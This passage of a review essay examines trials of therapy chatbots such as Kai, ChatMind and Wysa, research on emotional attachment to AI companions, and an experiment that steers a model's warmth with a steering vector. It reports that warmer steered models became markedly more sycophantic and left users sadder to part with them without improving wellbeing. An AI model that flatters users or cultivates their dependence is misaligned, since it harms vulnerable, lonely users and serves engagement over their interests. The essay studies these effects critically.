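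In the trial, Kai beat this group programme on anxiety, well-being and life satisfaction, but that does not show that Kai beats good human therapy, because the human treatment had no detectable effect on the measure where Kai did best. A patient choosing between Kai and weekly individual CBT learns little from the trial. ISRCTN describes a planned second experiment that would compare Kai with individual sessions at the university's counselling service. That would be a much better test, but the registry entry, last edited in April 2026, lists no separate results for it.

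Kai looks more effective when measured by how many users fell below a GAD-7 score of 10, the usual threshold for clinical anxiety. Of the 92 Kai users who began at 10 or higher, 52 (56.5%) were below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 10.4% in group therapy and 7.3% on the waitlist. These percentages are consistent with the small average change because most students started below the threshold and had less room to improve, and because a drop from 10 to 9 counts as a success. The waitlist figure is surprisingly low, since scores near a threshold tend to drift across it in both directions. Among those who began above the threshold for depression, 46.5% of Kai users were below it after 12 weeks, compared with 26.4% in group therapy and 14.1% on the waitlist. Three months later these differences were no longer significant.

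Kai's users still had lower average anxiety at the three-month follow-up, scoring 6.18, against 8.53 for group therapy and 8.78 for the waitlist. But only 64% of the students completed the follow-up, and the scores at every stage were self-reported.

The lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, also has a stake in the result as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot (ConsultantLive, 2026). An independent assistant ran the randomisation, and the analysts did not know which students were in which group, which helps protect against bias. But although the npj report calls the trial preregistered, the researchers registered it on 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began. ISRCTN also lists substance use as a primary outcome, but neither report does. These problems do not make the anxiety result false, but a team with no ties to the company needs to repeat it.

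### Other trials and the pooled results

If Kai helped patients, it is hard to tell which part of it helped. A small trial run from Palacký University in the Czech Republic came closer to the comparison Kabrel wants. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment. ChatMind delivers solution-focused therapy, in which the patient describes a problem and works out a small step towards solving it. The researchers asked the ChatGPT group to treat ChatGPT as a therapy chatbot and talk to it about whatever was bothering them. Both chatbot groups were supposed to complete nine conversations in three weeks.

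ChatMind reduced depression scores on the PHQ-9 by d = 0.47 compared with no treatment, and ChatGPT reduced them by d = 0.44. The two chatbots differed by about a fifth of a point on the 27-point scale. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all their sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group.

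The trial was too small to establish that specialised therapy software adds little to a capable general-purpose assistant, though that is one reading of the result. It had 147 participants, with 44 in the ChatMind group and 60 in the ChatGPT group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. If ChatMind were somewhat better or worse than ChatGPT, the trial would probably miss it. Even so, a company that sells a therapy chatbot now has a reason to show that its product outperforms the assistant its customers already have.

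A test in the British health service, under more ordinary conditions, had a weaker result. For *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) offered the app Wysa to London patients waiting for talking therapy. Wysa uses AI to interpret what people type, but draws its exercises and content from a fixed library. Over 12 weeks, average PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it.

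The trial was too small for those two numbers to prove that the app did nothing. The researchers had planned for 480 patients. They invited 625, randomised 76 and had complete results for 46, of whom 16 were in the control group. Their estimate of Wysa's effect ranges from a benefit of 2.8 points to a harm of 3.4, and they had considered a two-point difference clinically meaningful. Patients in both groups also averaged nearly six sessions of ordinary therapy during the trial, which left less room for an app to make a difference.

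Only 99 of the 625 invited patients agreed to take part. Trials that recruit by advertisement would miss this low uptake, because the people who answer have already shown some interest in using a chatbot. Of the four patients who gave interviews, one found Wysa's tone free of judgement, while another warned that a vulnerable person "can take it as being sarcastic or criticising".

An older trial compared the scripted app Woebot with a clinician-led CBT group. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes Woebot as noninferior to the group in reducing depression after four weeks, but it also notes that the trial reported no significance testing. The claim of noninferiority is therefore weakly supported.

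Meta-analyses combine the results of many trials, so the quirks of any one study affect them less. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots in the management of depressive and anxiety symptoms* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) covered 39 randomised trials found by October 2025, before the Kai results came out. Chatbots reduced depression by g = 0.31 and anxiety by g = 0.28 compared with control groups. An effect of 0.31 leaves the average chatbot user less depressed than about 62% of the control group. If scores varied as much as they did in the Kai trial, this effect would be about a point and a half on the PHQ-9.

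That average combines groups of patients with very different results. The effect on depression was 0.64 in people with a diagnosed condition or clinical-level symptoms, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms, and close to zero in everyone else. Sohn and colleagues warn that people with very high scores tend to improve with or without treatment. In a randomised trial, though, this should lower scores in both the treatment and control groups, so it can't easily explain a difference between them. A simpler explanation is that people who aren't depressed have few symptoms to reduce. The clinical samples also varied a good deal, and some consisted of people with diabetes, arthritis or insomnia.

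The evidence is poor. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of the 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew which treatment they were getting and then rated their own symptoms. They also found signs that trials with disappointing results for depression had gone unpublished. Twenty-three of the trials reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on harm. That is a serious omission, given that staff had to step in 28 times during the Therabot trial.

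Only eight of the 39 trials used generative AI, and their combined effect was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were so few. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials of generative chatbots, including some that combined generated replies with scripted ones. The average effect was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.59, so it only just reached significance. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new and similar chatbot would probably fall, ran from −0.85 to 1.67, which covers everything from substantial harm to an enormous benefit. The modest average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular app will do. The pooled trials tested systems from 2025 or earlier, and current models may perform differently.

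Zhang and colleagues found one feature associated with better results. Chatbots built mainly for social interaction and emotional support had an estimated effect of 0.77, while those built for specific tasks, such as completing exercises, had almost none. This comparison was between separate trials that differed in many other ways, and the 0.77 estimate was very uncertain. If the difference is real, companionship may be part of what makes the treatment work, in which case a developer could not remove it to prevent dependence without losing some of the benefit.

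### Who benefited from Kai

Shoshani and colleagues examined this possibility in more detail in the Kai trial. Before treatment, they measured the students' loneliness, how supported they felt by other people, and their attachment style. People with an anxious attachment style worry about rejection and seek a lot of reassurance, while those with an avoidant style are uncomfortable relying on others. The researchers then estimated how much Kai reduced anxiety in students at the low and high ends of each measure.

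| Measured before treatment | Effect on anxiety when low (points) | Effect on anxiety when high (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −1.14 | −2.92 |
| Anxious attachment | −1.55 | −2.60 |
| Avoidant attachment | −1.99 | −2.41 |
| Perceived social support | −2.65 | −2.11 |

Loneliness made the most difference to how much students benefited. Kai reduced anxiety about two and a half times as much in the loneliest students as in the least lonely, and the loneliest also improved more on depression and well-being. Anxiously attached students benefited more too. The differences for avoidant attachment and social support were only about half a point, too small to matter much when choosing a treatment.

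Some of this pattern may not be specific to AI, since lonelier students also had larger reductions in anxiety in group therapy. But in well-being, lonely students gained more than others from Kai and less than others from the groups. This may be because joining a group of 20 strangers is hard for someone who already feels cut off from people.

The loneliest students also wrote about twice as much to Kai as the least lonely, roughly 2,490 words a week compared with 1,217. The report estimates that the two groups spent 124 and 61 minutes a week on it, but both estimates work out at 20 words a minute. The minutes therefore seem to have been calculated from the word counts, so they are not independent evidence of the difference.

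To test whether usage explained the greater benefit, the researchers combined loneliness, low support and insecure attachment into a single score for what they call relational vulnerability. Students with higher scores sent more messages (a standardised coefficient of 0.41), and students who sent more messages had larger falls in anxiety (−0.44). The product of these coefficients, −0.18, is the part of the link between vulnerability and improvement that runs through usage. The total link was −0.22. After accounting for usage, the direct link was −0.02 and not significant, so heavier use of Kai statistically explained why vulnerable students improved more.

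It is unclear whether the usage caused the improvement, because students were randomly assigned to Kai but decided for themselves how much to write. As with the users of Limbic's app, those who were already feeling better may have kept going while others gave up. By week 12, about 39% of the students were no longer active. Shoshani and colleagues also ran the analysis of usage after the fact and describe it as exploratory. In the JAMA report, they found that students who felt a stronger therapeutic alliance with Kai used it more and improved more, but people may feel closer to a program because they are getting better.

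Taken at face value, the findings strongly support the hope for AI therapy. Students with nobody to call at midnight can use Kai, and the lonelier students in the trial used it most and benefited most. Other forms of help often don't reach such people. None of the students was in therapy when the trial began, and the lonelier ones had, or felt they had, fewer friends to turn to instead.

The students who relied on Kai most were those with the fewest other people to rely on, so they would have the most to lose if it closed, changed or began to replace human contact. If benefit depends on heavy use, developers have a reason to increase usage whether they want patients to recover or only want revenue. At the end of the trial, 76% of Kai users wanted to continue, compared with 58% of those in the therapy groups. This could reflect satisfaction or early dependence, and the trial can't distinguish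 the two because it didn't measure dependence on Kai or changes in loneliness as outcomes. Shoshani and colleagues themselves warn that anxiously attached users may become overly dependent on such systems and avoid human contact.

Kai users may also have become less interested in human help. ISRCTN shows that the researchers expected this from the start. According to Hurroz's *Times Are Changing*, a summary of the JAMA report by a company that sells an AI journalling tool, about three in ten students in each group wanted to see a therapist at the beginning. By the end, that share had fallen among Kai users and risen among those on the waitlist. The fall may mean that these students felt better, or that some who still needed treatment had settled for a chatbot.

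A further trial could distinguish recovery from dependence by withdrawing Kai from a randomly chosen half of its users after 12 weeks. If the lonely students in that half kept their gains and saw as much of other people as before, they would have learned something from Kai that they could use without it. If their anxiety returned within days, their improvement would have depended on continuing to use Kai.

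## How people become attached to a chatbot

The loneliest students in the Kai trial wrote to the chatbot the most and improved the most, but a person can write to a chatbot a lot without being attached to it. Psychologists use "attachment" in a fairly strict sense, which goes back to John Bowlby's work on the bond between infants and their caregivers. In Bowlby's theory, fear or distress activates an innate system that drives people towards someone they see as reliable and protective. A toddler who falls over runs to a parent, and an adult who loses a job phones a partner. Later researchers extended the theory to adult relationships, and then to one-sided ties with celebrities and even to treasured objects, which people are more likely to rely on when those close to them have let them down.

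Attachment has four markers: seeking closeness to an attachment figure, distress at separation, turning to the figure for comfort (a "safe haven") and using it as a secure base. A secure base makes a person feel safe enough to explore because they can return to it. For example, a toddler will wander further across a playground while a parent sits on the bench.

De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that users of companion apps show all four markers. De Freitas, who works at Harvard Business School, helped run several of the studies that his working paper cites. The evidence is much better for some markers than for others.

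### The four markers in chatbot users

In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, Replika users rated how close they felt to their companion and to various people in their lives. They felt closer to the companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users, in a similar survey, ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Interviews with 14 Replika users offer weaker evidence of closeness. They described talking to the app every day, for anything from a few minutes to several hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others used it at lunch or before bed, but this could be habit.

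Distress at separation is harder to study, because companies seldom take a chatbot away entirely. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after major updates to Replika and ChatGPT, in which some users wrote about the change as the loss of someone they knew. People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably keener on it than most users. The researchers also asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. The users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed about the companion than about the rest, but they expected to mourn it more than anything except the pet. The comparison is clever because people are disappointed to lose a useful tool but rarely mourn it. However, these users were predicting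 their feelings, which people often do badly.

*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 52 Chinese adults who confided in an AI or thought of it as a friend or partner. Thirty-three described bad reactions to the AI being unavailable or losing its memory. But the interviewers had asked how people would feel if the AI no longer remembered them, which is a somewhat leading question.

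The evidence for comfort is stronger because some of it comes from experiments. Talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, about as much as talking to a stranger and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. But in an experiment the researcher tells people to start the conversation, and a safe haven is somewhere a person goes unprompted. Twenty of the people Chen and colleagues interviewed did seek out their AI to confide in when they were upset. Therabot's users, who often wrote to it in the middle of the night, may have been doing the same.

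De Freitas describes the evidence for a secure base as the most tentative. In a six-week study, college students with a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without one. In a survey of American teenagers, 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions. Neither result shows that people take more risks because they have the companion to return to, and a teenager can practise with a companion without being attached to it.

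This gap in the evidence matters because the secure base is much of what makes attachment good for people. A toddler who clings to a parent and never plays has the other three markers. An adult with only those three may be closer to emotional dependence than to a healthy bond.

### How a bond grows

Suppose a hospital porter called Daniel asks ChatGPT to help him word an email to his manager about the rota. He mentions that he has worked four weekends in a row and nearly cried on the bus. ChatGPT tidies up the email and adds that four weekends without a break would wear anyone down. Daniel hadn't asked for sympathy, and he is surprised by how much better he feels.

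A few days later Daniel argues with his brother and opens the app, this time with no email to write. It is past midnight, but the chatbot answers at once. The software has stored the earlier conversation, so the chatbot asks whether the manager ever replied, and Daniel doesn't have to explain his life from the beginning, as he would with a new friend. Within two months he opens the app on the way home most nights, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

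Daniel's feeling understood is the best-supported step in this story. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* reports research in which perceived responsiveness, the sense that a chatbot understands and validates the user, was the key to forming a bond. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, "feeling heard" explained the relief from loneliness better than the chatbot's conversational skill did.

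Memory and privacy seem to help too. Psychology in Action's *Artificial Affection* describes a study in which 26 adults kept diaries about two mental health chatbots for four weeks. By the end, 18 said they had formed a bond. In interviews, participants said they wanted empathy, a private space without judgement, continuity between conversations, and a chatbot that matched their own style. They decided for themselves what counted as a bond, so some may have meant little more than that they liked the chatbot.

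Relief may turn into habit partly because it doesn't last. In a week-long experiment that De Freitas cites, people felt less lonely after each daily session, but the benefit did not build up over the week. If Daniel feels better for an evening but the relief is gone by the next afternoon, he has a reason to come back, and each return makes the next more automatic.

Like Weizenbaum's secretary, Daniel can go through all of this knowing that he is typing to software. Many of the people Chen and colleagues interviewed spoke of their AI as having a mind of its own, and some acknowledged in the same interview that it was a program. The researchers use "emotional realism" to describe how people treat the intimacy as real because their own feelings are real.

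### From tasks to confidences

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that people commonly start using chatbots for emotional support without having decided to. They think this resembles a friendship at work more than the case public debate tends to imagine, in which a lonely person downloads a companion app on purpose. Two colleagues collaborate on something, one lets slip a personal worry, and the other is kind about it. A chatbot's privacy and constant availability make such disclosures easier.

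Tait (2026) describes an extreme case in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*. Vera, a 44-year-old from Massachusetts, began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was exchanging declarations of love with a customised version of Claude called Theodore. She told Tait that it "just kind of happened".

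It is hard to know how often people become attached this way. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, which suggests that many did not set out to find one. But the community consists of people who ended up interested in companions, so their accounts show how some attachments began, not how many people who ask a chatbot practical questions become attached to it. Shi and colleagues also report that emotional support accounts for only around 3% of interactions on general-purpose platforms, which would be consistent with many people having an occasional personal conversation and going no further.

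Shi and colleagues also argue that a good experience with a chatbot changes what people expect, and so whom they turn to next. Daniel's brother may be asleep, distracted or on the manager's side, and after a dozen patient replies from ChatGPT, phoning him seems like more effort. They call this path dependence, meaning earlier choices make some later ones easier and others harder. They point to an experiment in which a month of daily personal conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's stated preferences towards AI. The researchers had assigned those people to discuss personal matters, so the result supports the claim about later choices but does not show that people start confiding in a chatbot without being asked to.

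### Why the bond might be unusually strong

De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects because they combine qualities that people usually find separately. A partner can understand why Daniel is upset about the rota but gets tired of hearing about it, while a dog is always glad to see him but can't understand why he is upset. De Freitas compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and humans on seven features: whether they respond to the person, seem empathetic, are available on demand, seem to have an inner life, validate the person's feelings, refrain from judging, and prompt the person to care for them. Only AI companions have all seven, at least to some degree, while humans fall short on availability and on not judging.

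This comparison gives a reason to expect strong attachment but doesn't measure it. In De Freitas's own surveys, Replika users felt closer to a family member than to the app and expected to mourn a pet more than the app. The bond looks unusually strong for technology, but not stronger than the closest bonds people already have.

ChatGPT doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory. It is also available at any hour, usually validates what people tell it, and can sound empathetic, yet its users felt less close to it than to any of the people they rated. Something else must also matter. It could be that Replika has a continuing character, or that people who want a relationship are more likely to download it. The survey can't separate these explanations because its participants chose their own apps.

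The person's history probably matters too. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a study in which people who worried more about rejection were more attached to the AI they used and reported more problematic use, particularly if they tended to see it as humanlike. Anxiously attached students also gained more from Kai, so the people most likely to develop problems with a chatbot may be among those it helps most.

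### The case against "attachment" and "addiction"

Other psychologists think researchers have been far too quick to use these words. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in Addictive Behaviors Reports by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They took 12 studies of people's relationships with robots and chatbots and checked whether what each had measured met strict definitions. They concluded that the studies show meaningful connections, but do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

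They also argue that researchers treat separate experiences as the same thing. Daniel might attribute thoughts to ChatGPT (anthropomorphism), feel that someone is there (social presence), or enjoy the company, all without being attached to it. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the app. This is evidence of comfort, which is one of the four markers. A survey of 7,027 people in four countries, reported by Silicon Canals, illustrates the problem. At least a third reported one or more "attachment-related behaviours", but the examples ranged from missing a chatbot after time away to being polite to it.

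Impram and colleagues also object to grouping different technologies together. People may form a different sort of bond with a care robot that looks like an animal and shares a room with them than with an app that produces text, and a scripted chatbot also differs from a language model.

The reviewers' standard for addiction is just as strict. Use is problematic when people lose control of the habit, let it crowd out the rest of life, or carry on despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not a disorder in itself. The reviewers found that involvement varied widely and that no single path led from warm feelings to illness. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) had already questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social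 chatbots.

UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes a study that compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction and found addictive patterns that affected people's daily lives. Such posts show that some users are struggling, but they cannot replace a clinical assessment or establish how common the problem is.

The review also has weaknesses. The reviewers lost the records of their original database searches and had to verify their sources later, and they do not claim that the 12 studies are exhaustive. They covered work up to 2025, but De Freitas and colleagues' study of mourning was published in a journal in 2026. Some people may be attached to chatbots even though the 12 studies did not prove it.

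The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se", and he doesn't treat it as an illness. They disagree mainly about whether he can add the markers together. His evidence for closeness and mourning comes mainly from Replika users, while that for a secure base comes largely from students and teenagers using other products. Impram and colleagues could accept each finding and still doubt that any one group of people has all four markers.

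To settle this, researchers would have to measure all four in the same people, starting when they first install an app. After some months, they could replace each person's companion for a few days with an equally capable chatbot that has a different character and no memory of the user. Someone who just likes having a good chatbot should soon take to the new one, while someone attached to the old companion should miss it and find the substitute less comforting after a bad day. To test for a secure base, they could ask users to do something frightening, such as giving a talk, and see whether those who can go back to their companion afterwards are more willing to try. Addiction would need different evidence, such as usage logs and clinical interviews from people who had tried and failed to stop, and carried on while their work or marriage suffered.

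### How questionnaires measure dependence

For now, researchers mostly have to rely on questionnaires, and the wording of the questions affects whom they count as dependent. One quick method is to adapt a scale for social media, smartphone or internet addiction to chatbots. Such scales cover craving, withdrawal, needing more to get the same effect, or trying and failing to cut back.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questions about addiction symptoms can fail to distinguish emotional dependence from functional dependence, which means needing a tool to get things done. A programmer who feels lost without ChatGPT and uses it more every month could score high without ever telling it anything personal. Other scales measure emotional closeness but not signs of dependence. A widow who tells a chatbot about her garden each evening and sees her friends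 at weekends could score high on one of these scales, although nothing is wrong.

Chen and colleagues built their questionnaire from 52 interviews with users. They extracted 477 passages, sorted them into 48 themes and then six broad dimensions, and turned these into questions. They put the questions to 673 Chinese users and used factor analyses to identify questions that people tended to answer in similar ways. The final version has 20 questions in four groups: emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy.

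The last group may partly reflect the choice of interviewees, since 35 of the 52 described their AI as a romantic partner and none was older than 35. Interviews with pensioners might have produced a different questionnaire. Factor analysis shows that the answers are correlated, not that a high score is harmful, and Chen and colleagues deliberately kept the scale neutral on that point.

The 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which its developers tested on 1,259 people, comes closer to measuring harm. It covers emotional closeness and respect for the AI, but also social substitution, or using AI in place of human contact.

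All of these scales depend on people knowing how they use chatbots, and some people may not know. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of people showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. A narrower definition of companionship would shrink the gap, but someone who drifted into confiding in a chatbot, as Daniel did, could easily say in good faith that they don't use it for companionship.

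*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes measuring how well a person adapts when a particular AI relationship changes or stops. Its hypothesis is that repeated difficulty in adapting can predict lasting distress or disruption to daily life, even after accounting for the person's general dependence on AI. By that standard, Daniel could feel very close to ChatGPT without cause for concern if he could go a week without it and ring his brother instead.

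## An experiment on AI warmth and dependence

In 2025, Kirk and colleagues tested whether an AI's warmth causes attachment. Surveys can't show this when the people in them chose their own chatbots, so the researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 British adults to chatbots with different levels of warmth. Participants talked to them over four weeks, long enough for a bond to form. The researchers then plotted the response to each level, as in a trial of different doses of a drug.

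The researchers call this warmth relationship-seeking behaviour. A relationship-seeking model shows a personality, jokes, expresses feelings, talks about itself and acts as if it has a personal stake in the user. Suppose a woman writes that she slept badly before a job interview. A cold model might list four ways to stay alert, while a warm one might say that it gets nervous before big days too, and ask her to come back and tell it how things went.

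### Setting the dose with a steering vector

The easiest way to make a chatbot warm or cold is to give it a written instruction, but users can override it. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who told a warm chatbot to behave more like a tool, models that relied on instructions scored about four points lower on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Participants in a trial could change the warmth they had been assigned in the same way, so the researchers altered the model's internal workings instead.

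A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers that each revise it. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer to push the model towards a trait. If h is the original list, v the steering vector and λ (lambda) the dose, the new list is

h' = h + λv

If h had only three numbers, it might be (2, 5, 1), and v might be (0.4, −0.2, 0.1). A dose of 0.5 changes h to (2.2, 4.9, 1.05), and a dose of −0.5 changes it to (1.8, 5.1, 0.95). The later layers then use the changed numbers, so the model writes a warmer or colder reply without being given any instruction that a user could override. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

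The vector has to point in the right direction. A simple way to find one, which *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses for other traits, is to collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Kirk and colleagues instead trained their vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold reply to the same message. For any reply r, let G(r) be the logarithm of how many times likelier the model is to write r once v has been added. Training adjusts v to minimise

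−log σ(β[G(warm reply) − G(cold reply)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant (0.1) that controls how far the model may depart from its original behaviour. The quantity shrinks as v makes the warm reply more likely and the cold one less likely. Half the training steps, chosen at random, subtract v and reward the cold reply instead, so the same vector can make replies warmer when added and colder when subtracted.

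In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the steered model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose from −1 to +1, with no matching loss of coherence. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, but its score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. Although the trial used a narrower range of doses, participants with a warmer model probably also had a more flattering one, and the results don't show how much of the effect came from each trait.

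### Who talked to what

All participants talked to Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that the researchers could steer because its weights are public. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five steering doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomised the type of conversation and whether the model had a memory. Half the participants discussed personal matters, choosing from 25 topics in health, careers and relationships, while the other half debated British policy with a model that argued for one side. Half of the participants in each group had a model with access to summaries of their earlier conversations. This made 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each.

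In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second trial used the same doses to test which effects need repetition. In it, 1,506 people from the same online pool had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

The researchers wanted to know whether "liking" and "wanting", which normally go together, would diverge over the month. They measured liking after every conversation by asking participants to rate the model from "dislike" to "like" and from "boring" to "engaging" on scales of 0 to 100. They measured wanting mainly through separation distress, asking participants each Friday how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". At the end, participants also said how likely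 they were to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future, and could choose whether to say goodbye to the model.

### Liking fades and sadness grows

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm models (doses of 0.5 and 1) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (−0.5 and −1) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the cold models. The total decline for the warm models was small, at about three points.

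Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose in every group, by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster at higher doses. The table gives the average gap between warm and cold models on the main measures, all on scales of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold (points) | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | +5.4 | Gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change in the gap |
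| Sadness at parting | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm models |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm models |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked before and after only |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |

A fall in excitement need not be a bad sign. Couples become less excited about each other over the years as their attachment deepens, and they usually come to understand each other better. But Kirk and colleagues stress that their participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, even as they became sadder to stop. This is their strongest evidence that something other than ordinary friendship was developing.

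The strength of this evidence depends on the question about sadness, and there are two reasons for doubt. The first is that the rise came mainly in the fourth week, when the conversations were about to end for good. On the first three Fridays, participants knew that the model would be back on Monday, so they were answering about a weekend apart rather than a permanent loss. The sudden rise may show that people mind losing a chatbot more than a break from it, rather than that their attachment had been growing steadily.

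The second is that sadness barely depended on what people had talked about. Those who had spent a month on their health, work and relationships were only 1.9 points sadder than those who had argued about policy, a difference that could easily be chance. Confiding in someone normally deepens a bond, so we would expect a larger gap if the question measured attachment well. Some participants may just have been sorry to see a paid study end, since 93% said they were enjoying it. This makes the average level of sadness weak evidence of dependence, but it can't explain why people with warm models were sadder than people with cold ones, since both groups were in the same study for the same pay.

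The goodbye test was designed to measure behaviour rather than rely on self-reports. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and offered them a last conversation or the chance to leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Forty-four per cent stayed to say goodbye, and they had reported more sadness than those who left (66 points against 36). But participants did not say goodbye significantly more often to the warm models as a group than to the cold ones, because they also said goodbye unusually often to the coldest model. The researchers suspect that people were curious about how such a stiff model would respond. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models.

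After a single session, only 28% said goodbye. This difference may not mean that attachment grows with exposure, because people weren't randomly assigned to one session or twenty, and those who signed up to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may have been keener on it from the start. Better evidence comes from comparisons within each trial, where the warmth of each person's model was assigned at random. A month with a warm model raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by nearly 6 points, while in the other trial one session with a warm model had no detectable effect a month later.

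The trial also tested whether a chatbot's memory strengthens the bond. Memory had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found the model, and little effect on most other measures. About 84% of people whose model had a memory thought it remembered them, compared with 33% of those whose model had none. People also thought warm models remembered more, whether or not those models had a memory. A friendly manner may therefore produce some of the feeling of being known that users attribute to memory. Four weeks of short chats also create much less shared history than the years some Replika users have spent talking to their chatbots.

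### The most effective dose

Four measures were highest at a dose of about 0.5 and lower at 1: how engaging people found the AI, how sad they were to part from it, how much they saw it as a friend, and how much they wanted AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A model that gushes, or talks about a childhood it never had, may remind people that it is an AI. The experiment tested only five doses, so the actual peak might be at 0.3 or 0.7.

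This finding would matter less if the chatbots on sale were all cold or all extremely affectionate. To measure how warm they are, the researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by large developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and by smaller ones. GPT-4.1 scored each reply for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model scored about the same as Llama would at a dose of 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.39).

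On this evidence, the typical 2025 assistant was roughly halfway between the neutral setting and the one that produced the most attachment. The estimate is based on one AI's judgement of single replies and doesn't cover models released in 2026, which could be higher or lower. One reason for the upward drift could be that developers tend to train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most appealing.

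### No gain in wellbeing

Some sadness at the end would be acceptable if a month of warm conversation had left people happier or less lonely. Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, and combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score. People with warm models did no better than people with cold ones on either score. The estimated differences were −0.02 and 0.05 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals rule out a benefit much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, which makes this null result unusually informative.

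Participants felt about three points more positive after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, though this benefit also shrank over the month.

A month of discussing personal matters left people with slightly worse emotional health than a month of debating policy did, by 0.09 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed personal matters were no worse off, and those who debated policy were somewhat better off. The researchers conclude that the personal conversations didn't harm people, but that people missed a chance to improve. Even that is tentative, because it again compares two groups that volunteered for different studies, and it is not obvious why debating policy with a chatbot should improve anyone's emotional health.

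The null result does not contradict the trials of Therabot and Kai, which compared software built for treatment with no treatment in people who had reported distress. Here the participants came from the general population, many had few symptoms to begin with, and the main comparison was between two styles of an assistant not trained for therapy. The result suggests that adding warmth to a general-purpose assistant is unlikely to improve its users' mental health within a month. The experiment did not test whether a warm manner helps a depressed patient stick with CBT. It also had no group that spent the same ten minutes a day with another person, a comparison that others have since made, as in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

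### Beliefs about AI consciousness

At the end of the month, participants answered questions about AI systems in general. One question was how conscious AI assistants seem, "regardless of whether" they are. Others were whether such systems really are conscious, feel emotions, know that they exist, or experience anything like pleasure and pain.

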